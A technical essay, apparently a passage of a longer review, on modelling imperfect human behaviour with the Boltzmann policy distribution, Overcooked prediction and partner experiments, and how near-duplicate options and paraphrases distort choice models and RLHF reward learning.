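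Laidlaw and Dragan measured cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that a model gives to what happens, so lower is better. The BPD's advantage was clearest for the most consistent people, as expected. But it also predicted people with a consistency of 0.5 better than the softmax did, although their past directions don't help predict their future ones. This is because all the simulated people walk straight to the tree and straight back, and the BPD soon learns that they don't turn round, while the softmax always gives turning round some probability. That part of the BPD's advantage has little to do with habits of direction, and a softmax with a higher β would have shared some of it.

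### Predicting people in Overcooked

The main test used Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and earn points by cooking and delivering soup. Other researchers had recorded pairs of people playing games of about three minutes each. At each of roughly 1,200 time steps, a model predicted which of six actions a player would take next. Assigning equal probability to all six actions gives a cross-entropy of log 6, or 1.79.

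Neither the trajectory-level softmax nor a policy trained to play well by playing with itself did better than that in any of the three kitchens. The BPD, with the transformer making the predictions, came close to behaviour cloning, which trains a network on recordings of other people playing in the same kitchen. The BPD used no recordings for training, only the rules of the game, its score and the player's actions so far. Variational inference did worse than the transformer, and a uniform base measure (α = 1) did worse than α = 0.2 in every kitchen. In several recorded games, a player returned to the same state and made the same poor move each time. The BPD came to predict that move, while the softmax kept predicting a different one.

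The comparison with chance needs care because most of the recorded actions were "stay", where the player does nothing. The game takes almost seven steps a second, so much of this inactivity may be the time a person needs to press the next key. A model can score well just by learning that players usually stay. If a player stays 60% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other five actions, a model that predicts using only those frequencies has a cross-entropy of 1.32, well below chance.

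To check for this, Laidlaw and Dragan trained a transformer on policies drawn from the base measure alone, with no information about the reward. On all actions, it predicted about as well as the BPD and behaviour cloning, mostly because it had learned to predict "stay". They also tested the models without the "stay" actions. The transformer then predicted poorly, while the BPD still did well. The softmax improved but remained worse than the BPD and behaviour cloning. On the remaining actions, the BPD predicted the right action slightly less often than behaviour cloning did.

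The results without "stay" are therefore the better evidence. They support the idea that knowing the goal and watching the player's habits are more useful together than either is alone. The main result, that the softmax is no better than chance, arises mostly because the model assigns a high probability to players continuing to move.

The result also depends on β. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both models because the simulated players earned almost nothing at lower values, which make choices more random. They did not fit β to the human players. Since β = 0 gives every option the same probability, a softmax with the best-fitting β can't do worse than chance on the data used to fit it, and might do noticeably better. Fitting β would still not let the model learn one player's habits.

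Another check compared the BPD to a network that started from random settings and learned by imitation during the game. Neither had earlier recordings of people, but the BPD generally predicted better. Its prior knowledge of sensible play seems to help when there are only three minutes of data.

### Playing with a partner

Better predictions of people should make a robot a better partner. To test this, Laidlaw and Dragan trained several robots, each to play well with a different model of people. The robot trained with the BPD played each game with a new policy drawn from the distribution, while the robot trained with the softmax always played with the same policy. All the robots then played with a "human proxy", a network trained to imitate people using recordings that the other models had not been trained on.

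The robots trained with the BPD scored higher than those trained with the softmax in all three kitchens. The robot trained with a behaviour-cloned model of people did better than the one trained by self-play, and the BPD robots approached its performance without needing the human data used for cloning. They did not always match it, for example in the kitchen where neither player can make soup alone.

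Memory made surprisingly little difference. One version of the BPD robot could use the partner's earlier actions, so it could in principle learn their habits and adapt, but it scored about the same as the version that saw only the current state. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that robots with memory are hard to train. The advantage over the softmax robot cannot depend on adapting to an individual, because the robot without memory has it too. It more likely comes from practice with a variety of partners.

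The proxy may also have hidden the value of memory, because it was one network, trained on many people, that chose its actions from the current state alone. If half of the players always go left round a counter and the other half always go right, such a network learns to go left half the time. It averages away the individual habits that the BPD is supposed to detect. Earlier research found that scores with such a proxy correlate well with scores with real people, so the comparison between robots is still informative. But it is a weak test of adaptation, and these robots did not play with real people in the study.

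### Habit or preference?

In all these experiments, the observer knew the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the BPD to improve reward inference too, but left this to future work. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover the right reward when it is unknown. The commute example shows how different the conclusions could be.

Suppose the observer considers two hypotheses. Under the first, the routes are worth 4, 5 and 1 as before, so route A is second-best. Under the second, A is worth 5 and B is worth 4, so A is the commuter's favourite. The table gives the odds in favour of the second hypothesis after the commuter has taken route A every day, with β = 1 and the uniform base measure.

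| Days on route A | Trajectory-level softmax | BPD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.7 to 1 |

The softmax model counts each day as new evidence, so its odds multiply by e every day. Under the BPD, the commuter chose a policy once, and further days only reveal more precisely which policy it was. Even a lifetime on route A therefore provides no more evidence of a preference than a single choice does under the softmax. An observer using the softmax soon becomes confident of a preference that doesn't exist if the commuter is only following a habit, while an observer using the BPD never becomes sure of a real preference. Repetition alone cannot distinguish habit from preference, so an observer would need to see what the commuter does when something disrupts the habit, such as a move to a new house.

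*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) attributes a person's consistent deviations to preference, modelling them as the pursuit of a hidden reward that differs from the game's. In one Overcooked kitchen, onion soup is the efficient choice, but a player may dislike onions and cook only tomato soup. A robot that has practised only with efficient partners puts onions in the tomato soup and ruins it.

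Yu and colleagues prepare a robot for such people by drawing random weights for events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, then training a simulated partner to pursue each resulting reward. Different rewards often produce the same behaviour, so the researchers keep only partners that differ in how often they cause these events. The robot then learns to play with all of these partners. It scored higher than robots trained without biased partners, both with simulated players and with real people, who also rated it the most helpful. This is stronger evidence of practical value than there is for the BPD, although the study did not compare the two methods.

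Yu and colleagues also prove that some hidden reward accounts for any fixed policy a person might follow. A hidden reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so already satisfies the theorem, which means the theorem doesn't show that people's mistakes are really preferences. Laidlaw and Dragan give a related warning that if a modeller makes the reward flexible enough, inferring it becomes equivalent to imitation, and the model can no longer predict from little data.

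### Other ways to model imperfect people

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) keeps the softmax over trajectories but lets β vary from state to state, so a person can be careful in familiar places and erratic in difficult ones. This captures some systematic mistakes, but not all. If β is set for the junction where the commuter chooses, no positive value of β gives route A a probability above 36%, because A is never more attractive than B.

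Lerner's formula instead multiplies the cost of each state on a route by that state's β. A low β on the streets of route A then makes the route's total cost seem lower, and it can become the most probable route. But this effect is indistinguishable from a change in the reward, so Lerner needs data from several people who share a reward and differ in β. Lerner planned to compare this model to the BPD on the Overcooked recordings but did not run the experiment.

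A small amount of human data may be a simpler solution. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, assume that people act more like an optimal player than a random one. They start their model of people from optimal behaviour and then train it on recordings, so it only has to learn how people fall short, not how to do the task. This greatly reduced the amount of human data needed and often produced better robot partners than human data alone.

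Some evidence from real people also suggests that adapting during a task helps. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024) tested a robot that updates its beliefs about an imperfect human partner as they work. Participants preferred it to a robot that followed fixed rules for when to interrupt or take control. The robot did not use the BPD, so the result supports adaptation in general rather than this particular prior.

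The largest comparison of human models comes from Laidlaw's later research. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without knowing the design. The paper compares eight models of the human builder, not including the BPD, using recordings of five people. For four of the eight, the table gives the cross-entropy for people who built alone and the share of the house the model completed in ten minutes.

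| Model of the builder | Cross-entropy | Completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, and guessing evenly among 20,000 would score 9.9. The approximately Boltzmann model therefore did worse than guessing, as it did in some respects in Overcooked. This was because it built too efficiently and gave almost no probability to much of what people did. Behaviour cloning predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Combining it with planning towards the goal predicted actions almost as accurately and built at a realistic speed.

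Laidlaw and colleagues used this combined model to train their assistant, then tested the assistant with real people. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the trained assistant than when they worked alone.

These results weaken the practical case for the BPD. Its main attraction was that it needs no human recordings, but eighteen recorded sessions were enough to train a useful model for a much more complicated game. However, the results support the BPD's central assumption, because behaviour cloning predicted people better when the network was given their earlier actions than when it was given only the current state. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that such a network can represent a mixture of different people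 and infer from a person's actions which kind of person it is predicting, much as an observer using the BPD does.

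## Does choosing among policies remove the near-duplicate problem?

The BPD can correct for near-duplicate paths that begin with a shared decision and split later, but not for those that are separate actions from the start. Laidlaw and Dragan designed the model to capture habits, and neither their paper nor its appendices discuss duplicate actions or paths. The results below are therefore calculations from their definitions, not published findings.

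### Four policies for three paths

Take the network in which three equally good paths lead from A to B, and paths 1 and 2 share a road that later forks. A deterministic policy names one action for every state. With two actions at A and two at the fork, there are four such policies:

| Action at A | Action at the fork | Resulting path |
|---|---|---|
| Shared road | Branch 1 | Path 1 |
| Shared road | Branch 2 | Path 2 |
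| Direct road | Branch 1 | Path 3 |
| Direct road | Branch 2 | Path 3 |

All four policies earn the same return. If the base measure weights them equally, each has probability 1/4, so path 3 gets 1/2 and the other two paths get 1/4 each. The trajectory-level softmax gives each path 1/3.

The last two policies are themselves duplicates, because they differ only in what the driver would do at a fork she never reaches. The BPD is a softmax over policies and satisfies IIA over them, so it counts both. Here the extra policy for path 3 offsets the extra path on the shared road. Merging policies that produce the same trip from A would leave three options, and each path would get 1/3 again.

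Counting the two policies separately makes sense if the driver has a habit for each junction, perhaps formed on other trips. It makes less sense if the driver plans only this trip, since someone who takes the direct road has no reason to decide what to do at the fork.

### The weight of a path

The same counting works on larger networks. Suppose every action has only one possible result, there is no discounting, no path visits a state twice, and all deterministic policies have equal base weight. Let n(s) be the number of actions available in state s. The total number of deterministic policies, N, is then the product of n(s) over all states.

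A path fixes the action in each state it visits and leaves the other states free. The number of policies that produce path ξ is therefore N divided by the product of n(s) over the states on the path. Each of these policies earns R(ξ), and N cancels when the probabilities are normalised, so

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ)) / Π n(s)

where the product runs over the states on ξ before the goal.

Knies and colleagues arrive at the same formula by assuming that drivers dislike large sets of options. In their model, a path's probability is proportional to exp(u − κ Σ log n), where u is the path's utility, n is the number of options at a junction, and the sum runs over the junctions on the path. Setting κ = 1 and u = βR gives the expression above. (They leave the starting junction out of the sum, but all paths share it, so it cancels.) On a single trip, a driver with κ = 1 therefore has the same probability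 of taking each route as a driver who chooses a policy this way. We can't tell from an estimate of κ based on single trips which kind of driver we are observing. The estimates from Borlänge, about 0.2 and 0.6, lie between the values for counting paths (κ = 0) and counting policies (κ = 1).

The uniform base measure over actions also gives these probabilities, with the soft value

V(s) = (1/β) log[(1/n) Σ exp(β Q(s, a))]

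*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this operator mellowmax and recommends it for learning algorithms. Pitis notes that mellowmax still produces a softmax over actions, so the odds between two actions depend only on their values. But mellowmax violates the value half of IIA, because removing one of several equally good actions does not lower the value.

Because the BPD matches choice aversion, it has the same side effects. At β = 1, adding the inferior side road to one of two equally good routes again raises the other route's probability to 0.66. Half the policies would now turn into the side road if they reached it, and those that do reach it get little weight because their return is low. On the trip back from B, each path again gets probability 1/3.

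### When policies are random

The BPD also includes policies that randomise, and for these the path formula is only approximate. Suppose a policy has a return of 0 half the time and 2 the other half. At β = 1, the BPD weights it by the exponential of its average return, which is e, or 2.72. The path formula would be exact if the weight were the average of the exponentials, (1 + e²)/2, or 4.19. The exponential curves upwards, so the BPD always gives less weight to policies with variable returns than the path formula would require.

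This makes no difference when every path has the same reward. All policies then have the same return, so the probability of a path depends only on the base measure. Laidlaw and Dragan's base measure treats the actions in a state symmetrically and draws the probabilities in different states independently. The paths in the three-path network therefore have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for any concentration α.

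When rewards are unequal, the probabilities depend on α. For a choice between options worth 1 and 0, with β = 1, choosing among deterministic policies gives the better option a probability of 0.73, as a softmax does. This falls to 0.67 for α = 0.2 and to 0.58 for α = 1. The side effect of the inferior side road also weakens, and with α = 1 it raises the other route's probability to 0.60 instead of 0.66.

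The predictions of policy choice and choice aversion differ more when paths can revisit a state. For the driver who can leave a junction or first circle one of three blocks, choice aversion with κ = 1 raises the probability of leaving at once from below 10% to 77%. A deterministic policy either leaves at once or circles forever at unlimited cost, so a BPD over deterministic policies predicts that the driver always leaves at once. This is an advantage of policies over paths, but it comes from requiring the same action on every visit to the junction, not from any treatment of similar options.

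### Where the duplicates return

If the walker's three right-hand paths separate at the first step, the starting state has four actions and the BPD gives each path a probability of 1/4. The left path gets 1/2 only if the right-hand paths begin with the same action and split later.

An even simpler change, splitting one action into two with identical results, has the same effect. If a modeller lists only "go left" and "go right" and both are equally good, each has probability 1/2. If the modeller then replaces "go right" with "turn right by 30 degrees" and "turn right by 31 degrees", the probability of going left drops to 1/3, as the train's does when the operator adds a blue bus.

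Useless actions also matter because they count towards the number of actions available in each state. Laidlaw and Dragan define one set of actions for all states, and in Overcooked every player always has the same six. If every state has K actions, two paths with the same number of steps have the same product of action counts, so the correction cancels.

To see why, suppose each state on the three-path network has three actions. Two of them lead towards B at A and at the fork, but only one does halfway along the direct road. Any other action means never reaching B, with a penalty so large that policies which fail to reach B have negligible weight. Of the 27 deterministic policies, nine reach B, three by each path, so each path has probability 1/3. The direct road no longer gains from having no fork, because a policy has more ways to fail on that road than at the fork.

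On the six-by-six grid, the same walker's path probabilities depend on which actions the modeller lists. If the modeller lists only moves towards the goal, a path along two edges is 16 times as probable as a staircase through the middle. If the modeller lists all five actions in every square, the 252 shortest paths are equally probable.

These choices also affect reward inference. The table shows the posterior probability of whichever hypothesis, "prefers left" or "prefers right", matches the walk. The rewards, priors and β are the same as before.

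| Right-hand paths | Policies | After the left path | After one right path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share their first step | Deterministic | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Share their first step | Random, α = 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Separate at the first step | Deterministic | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Separate at the first step | Random, α = 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The first two rows assume that the only choices are which side to take and, on the right, which of the three paths to take. In the last two rows, a walk on the left is still stronger evidence than a walk on the right. Random policies shrink the difference mainly because they make every walk less informative.

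### Similarity or branching?

LESS compares trajectories by their features, whereas the BPD depends on when the trajectories separate and how many actions each state offers. The table gives the probability of going left when one path goes left and three go right. All four paths are equally good, the left path resembles none of the others, and the BPD uses deterministic policies.

| Right-hand paths | Trajectory-level softmax | LESS | BPD |
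|---|---|---|---|
| Alike, separate at the first step | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Alike, share the first step | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share the first step, then differ completely | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Alike, share the first step, same number of actions in every state | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

"Alike" here means a similarity of 1. In the last row, the additional actions fail to reach the goal. LESS gives the intuitive answer in every row, but only because the modeller supplied the right similarities. Bobu and colleagues point out that LESS can also compare whole trajectories without chosen features, though it still needs a distance and a bandwidth. The BPD instead needs a list of actions, which can be just as arbitrary.

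The BPD has an advantage over LESS when the same person walks past the table again. Under LESS, with a known reward, the walker in the second row goes left with probability 0.50 on every walk. Under the BPD with α = 1, one walk on the left raises the probability of another to 0.67.

The online study of LESS does not show which correction describes people better. A BPD over deterministic policies makes the same prediction as LESS if the right-hand paths begin with one shared action, and the same prediction as the softmax if each path is a separate action.

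### A base measure that respects similarity

A combined model could keep the distribution over policies and change its base measure to account for similarity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the base measure for trajectories as the product, over all steps, of a reference measure over actions and the environment's transition probabilities. A modeller could give similar actions smaller weights in the reference measure and let those weights vary from state to state.

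One option is to reuse the weights that Procaccia and colleagues give to answers in pairwise comparisons, which are based on each item's share of the surrounding space. Suppose the walker can set off at any angle from −60 to 60 degrees, and the list contains one left-hand direction at −40 and three right-hand ones at 30, 40 and 50. The left-hand direction then gets a weight of 0.46 instead of 0.25.

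The Dirichlet distribution can use such weights directly, because it allows a separate concentration for each action. If we split an action with concentration 1 into three copies with concentration 1/3 each, their total probability has the same distribution as the original action's probability, so the predictions for the other actions don't change. Laidlaw and Dragan instead give every action the same concentration.

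Equalising the weights isn't enough to describe habits, however. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that people tend to take "similar actions in similar states", but their base measure doesn't encode which actions or states are similar. Someone who passes the table on the right today may take a slightly different path tomorrow, but they will probably still pass on the right. A nested base measure can represent this by first drawing a probability for each side, then dividing the right side's probability among its paths.

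The table compares three base measures after one walk along one of the right-hand paths. All paths are equally good, and all concentrations are 1 except in the second row, where each right-hand path has a concentration of 1/3.

| Base measure | Left, before | Left, after | Each other right path, before | Each other right path, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal actions | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
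| Right-hand paths share one weight | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nested by side | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In the first two rows, the walk lowers the probabilities of the other right-hand paths and the left path by the same proportion, as if they were equally unlike the path the walker took. In the nested model, the other right-hand paths become more likely relative to the left one. Pitis also recommends grouping similar actions into nests, using a nested logit. Pitis's nested logit gives the left path a probability of 0.45 when the inverse temperature inside the right-hand nest is five times the inverse temperature between nests. But in that model, one walk does not change the prediction for the next.

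Laidlaw and Dragan's training method could accommodate a nested base measure, because the discriminator only needs sample policies from it. Deciding which actions in which states belong together is harder. Another option is to apply LESS to policies, dividing each policy's weight by its total similarity to the others, with similarity measured by the trips they produce. On the three-path network, the two policies that take the direct road then count as one. If paths 1 and 2 have similarity s, the direct path gets probability (1 + s)/(3 + s), which is 1/2 for identical paths and 1/3 for completely different ones. LESS over paths gives the same result, but the version over policies can also learn from earlier trips. With many states, though, comparing every pair of policies would take a lot of computation.

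*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* defines a test for learned rewards that one could adapt to these models. A model passes if, for any tolerance, adding a close enough copy changes the result by less than that tolerance. The BPD with equal concentrations fails when the copy is a new action, because the probability of going left falls from 1/2 to 1/3 however close the copy is. LESS with a fixed bandwidth comes close to passing, although even an exact copy can shift the weights of dissimilar options by about half a percentage point. The nested model passes if the copy joins the right nest, but if a sharp cutoff assigns actions to nests, moving an action slightly can change the model's predictions abruptly.

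## Does the same problem arise when the trajectories are texts?

A language model's answer is also a trajectory, and most answers have many paraphrases. These near-duplicates can badly distort the reward that developers learn from people's choices. They matter less when the trained model generates answers, because training usually starts from an existing model, whose probabilities act as the base measure.

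### The optimum over texts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the model adds the token to the end of the text. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

In the usual form of RLHF, developers learn a reward r(y) from people's choices between answers and then train the model to maximise

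E[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises π for moving away from π₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum with a multiplier, as in the maximum-entropy argument for paths:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y′) exp(β r(y′))

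The sum runs over all possible texts. The formula is the trajectory-level softmax with π₀ as its base measure, and it reduces to the ordinary softmax when π₀ is uniform. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had the same formula by the mid-2000s, and researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

The formula still satisfies a form of IIA, because the odds between two texts depend only on their rewards and their probabilities under π₀. But branching no longer adds value to an unfinished text, because the sum inside the logarithm of the soft value becomes an average, as it does with the uniform base measure over actions. Here the average is weighted by π₀.

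### Ten paraphrases and one other answer

Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. A softmax with a uniform base measure gives each response a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together get 91% and the one distinct response gets 9%. A hundred paraphrases would together get 99%.

Now suppose the reference model gives the ten paraphrases 5% each and the distinct response 50%. The rewards are equal, so the exponentials cancel and the trained model keeps the same probabilities. The paraphrases would still total 50% if the reference model divided that 50% among a hundred of them.

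The reference model can still favour the paraphrases. If it gives them 91% and all the rewards are equal, the optimum does too. The number of paraphrases can also matter when their rewards differ. Suppose five of the ten are worth 0.5 more than the distinct response and five are worth 0.5 less. The paraphrases' combined share rises from 50% to 53% at β = 1 and to 86% at β = 5. That is reasonable if some phrasings are better than others. But if the differences are errors in the learned reward, an answer with many phrasings is more likely to include one whose reward is too high.

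Anyone who infers a reward from the trained model's output also needs to know π₀. If one distinct response has probability 50% and ten paraphrases have 5% each, an observer who assumes a uniform base measure will conclude that the distinct response is worth (log 10)/β more than each paraphrase, even though their rewards are equal.

Real training may not reach this optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

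### How copies distort the learned reward

Developers usually fit the reward r(y) with a softmax over the answers that people were choosing between. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong. In its simplest example, the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at someone's favourite pet. If half of all people prefer dogs, half should choose "dog" whether or not "feline" is on offer. But a softmax fitted to the choice between "dog" and "cat" predicts that the share choosing "dog" drops to a third when "feline" is added. The same error occurs in the bus example, where the near-duplicates are buses of different colours.

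The damage comes when a softmax is used to infer rewards from choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and everyone chooses among two answers of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The majority splits evenly between the two popular answers, so the three get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. A softmax can match these shares only by assigning the unpopular answer a reward ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 higher than that of each popular answer. With one answer of each kind, it would correctly assign the popular answer the higher reward, by ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41.

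The error is ln 2, the logarithm of the number of copies, just as three right-hand paths at the table added ln 3 to the inferred preference for the left. Copies in the data lower an answer's learned reward, but copies under a uniform base measure raise its share of the final distribution. The two effects would cancel if the developers also used a uniform base measure over these three texts with β = 1, and the popular kind would again get 60%. If the reference model instead gives each kind half the probability, the effects don't cancel, and the unpopular answer gets 57% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 10.

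For menus of any size, a fitted softmax scores one kind of answer higher than the other only if people choose it more often than its share of the options, counting only menus that contain both kinds. In pairs, that share is always one half, so any majority is enough, but in larger menus it depends on the model that generates the options. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, 60% of people preferred the first kind of answer and the base model produced it 80% of the time. By their formula, that kind makes up 66% of the options in mixed menus of four, so the softmax scores the other kind higher despite the 60% majority. The required majority grows as the base model produces the preferred kind more often.

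### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues also tested this with real language models, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, while GPT-4 tended to add some detail. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. In 30% of cases it was asked for a concise answer, and in the other 70% the request came from someone who wanted to learn more. It picked GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, regardless of how many of them were among the options.

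The researchers trained reward models, built on a very small version of Google's PaLM 2, on 800 choices. A reward model trained on choices between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. One trained on choices between one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers did so in less than 50% of pairs, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

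The rule above predicts this reversal, but only narrowly. GPT-4's answers made up 75% of the options and received about 70% of the choices. If they had received 80%, the ranking would have been correct. The experiment used simulated annotators and models from 2023, and it reports one question, although Xu and colleagues say others gave similar results. It shows that a reward model of realistic design can make the error, but it doesn't measure how often the error occurs in commercial training, where answers are usually compared in pairs.

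### Which training methods are affected?

Xu and colleagues examined four methods. The table shows when near-duplicates can make each one favour the less popular kind of answer.

| Method | What it fits to people's choices | Fails with |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, then policy optimisation | A separate reward for each text | Three or more options |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | The text's probability relative to the reference model | Three or more options |
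| Inclusive learning | The text's own probability | Two or more options |
| Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) | The text's own probability, with a margin | Two options already |

DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as (1/β) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, so it doesn't need to learn a separate reward. DPO and reward learning therefore make the same mistakes with large menus, and both avoid them with pairs.

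Inclusive learning is meant to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. If 60% of people choose a popular text over an unpopular one, it makes the popular text 1.5 times as probable. That is correct for each pair, but the model then samples from all texts. With 10 popular texts and m unpopular ones, the popular kind gets a total probability of

15 / (15 + m)

This is 60% for m = 10 and 13% for m = 100. The learned preference between two texts is right, and the distortion comes entirely from counting texts in the final distribution. DPO avoids this because it measures each text's probability relative to π₀. If the reference model spreads a fixed share of probability over a hundred texts, each one starts with a low probability and the fit does not raise it.

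Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning and SLiC to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words can be phrased in far more ways than one that takes ten. Long answers could then dominate even if most people prefer short ones. Xu and colleagues did not test this prediction on a real language model.

### Why one comparison can't reveal a violation

A single choice between two answers involves only one list of options, so it can't show whether the odds change when the list does. If 70% of people choose the first answer, a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3) fits perfectly, and a different reward difference would fit any other percentage.

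Preferences across several pairs can contradict the softmax. If 60% of people prefer B to A and 90% prefer A to C, the softmax requires the odds of B over C to be 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, so 93% should prefer B to C. The actual figure could be 55%. Majority preferences can even form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no reward function can fit. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that under mild assumptions such cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows.

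But near-duplicates can pass even this test. If people are as likely to prefer dogs as cats, choices between any two of "dog", "cat" and "feline" split evenly, as they would for three equally popular but unrelated pets. As with the left and right paths, the difference appears only when people choose among all three.

Disagreement between people can also cause reversals in pairwise data, even without near-duplicates. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF chose the majority's favourite when there were two answers, but gave almost all the probability to the other of those two when the data included a third. This violates IIA in the sense used in voting theory, where the group's ranking of two options should not depend on a third.

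### Repairing the reward

Xu and colleagues suggest turning a choice from a large menu into several pairwise comparisons, but warn that this may have other flaws. The conversion fails in their own example if the chosen answer counts as beating each rejected one. The unpopular answer then beats each popular answer in 40% of the choices and loses to it in 30%, so fitting the softmax gives the same ln(4/3) as before. The conversion works if people rank all three answers, because the majority then places both popular answers above the unpopular one, and each beats it in 60% of comparisons.

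A nested logit addresses the cause by letting similar answers compete mainly with each other. If the inverse temperature inside the nest is five times the one between nests, Pitis's ten paraphrases get a combined 61% of the probability instead of 91%. In the three-answer example, a nested model ranks the popular answer first if the ratio of the inverse temperature between nests to the one inside them is below 0.58. Developers would need menus with different mixes of answers to estimate that ratio, and a way to assign answers to nests. To Pitis's knowledge, RLHF with nested preferences was an open direction in July 2026.

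The closest evidence comes from the correlated model of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, which learns how similar items are from choices of the best of three. They gave it a person's ranking of four items and asked it to predict the preference between two others. On simulated data with strong correlations and no differences in average value, it was right 79% of the time, while an ordinary softmax did no better than chance. On real data the gain was small. The correlated model was right 68% of the time for sushi, compared with 66% for the softmax, and both were right 61% of the time for jokes.

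Similarity also matters when someone has to pick several options, as the sushi data show. Under the softmax model, the best menu of two was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. Under the correlated model, sea urchin, which people either love or hate, replaced one of the tunas, and more people found their favourite on the menu. None of these datasets contained answers from a language model.

For pairwise data, the best-developed remedy is the similarity weighting that Procaccia and colleagues proposed in 2025. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that near-copies should be expected in such data because annotators usually see answers from a model that concentrates on a few kinds of answer. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but not paraphrases. The survey also warns that a large β can magnify small errors in the reward.

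The proof that this weighting is robust to near-copies assumes many comparisons between every pair of answers, but in practice each answer may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest first grouping answers by shared features and treating each group as one option. Apart from the proof, their only evidence is the constructed Paris example.

### Discounting common answers during training

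Other researchers apply similar weights while the model learns from a reward. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the average for that prompt. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) sorts the answers by solution strategy and divides each answer's advantage (its score relative to that average) by f^α, where f is the number of answers that use its strategy and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1, six equally good answers that use one strategy have the same combined weight as a single answer that uses another.

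This resembles LESS with similarities of 0 and 1, except that f depends on how often the current model uses a strategy. One text written six times therefore counts the same as six paraphrases, and the method counteracts the model's tendency to repeat a strategy, whether or not that strategy has many phrasings.

*ReCo* (2026) reduces the weight of answers that the model is likely to produce repeatedly. It doesn't group answers, arguing that exact duplicates are rare in open-ended writing and that judging equivalence requires an outside criterion. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), the reward depended on both the quality and the variety of a set of answers. Ordinary GRPO ended with little variety in every run, while a version that credited each answer with its contribution to the set stayed diverse. These results concern the variety of a model's output, not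 whether the underlying reward is right.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Researchers who measure a language model's uncertainty have dealt with paraphrases more directly. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when both are correct. If ten paraphrases of one answer have 6% each and a different answer has 40%, the different answer is the most probable text, even though the paraphrased answer has 60% in total. They reweight each option by its probability in that kind of task before the model sees the particular question, which amounts to changing the base measure. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) considers choosing the most probable meaning instead of the most probable text.

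Semantic entropy, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) credits to Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, builds on the same idea. A program samples several answers, groups two together if each implies the other, adds up the probabilities in each group, and computes the entropy over groups. The reference model gives ten paraphrases 5% each and a distinct answer 50%, so its entropy is 1.84 over texts and 0.69 over meanings. If the eleventh text were also a paraphrase, the entropy over texts would still be 1.84, but the entropy over meanings would be zero.

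Strict groups cannot show that two answers are related but not equivalent, the same weakness that Bobu and colleagues found in exact feature matches. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, a version that uses graded similarities and reduces to semantic entropy when the similarities form separate blocks. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by their distance in a learned representation. *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes that semantic entropy fails in some situations, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* cites a 2026 finding that the usual approximations are too low.

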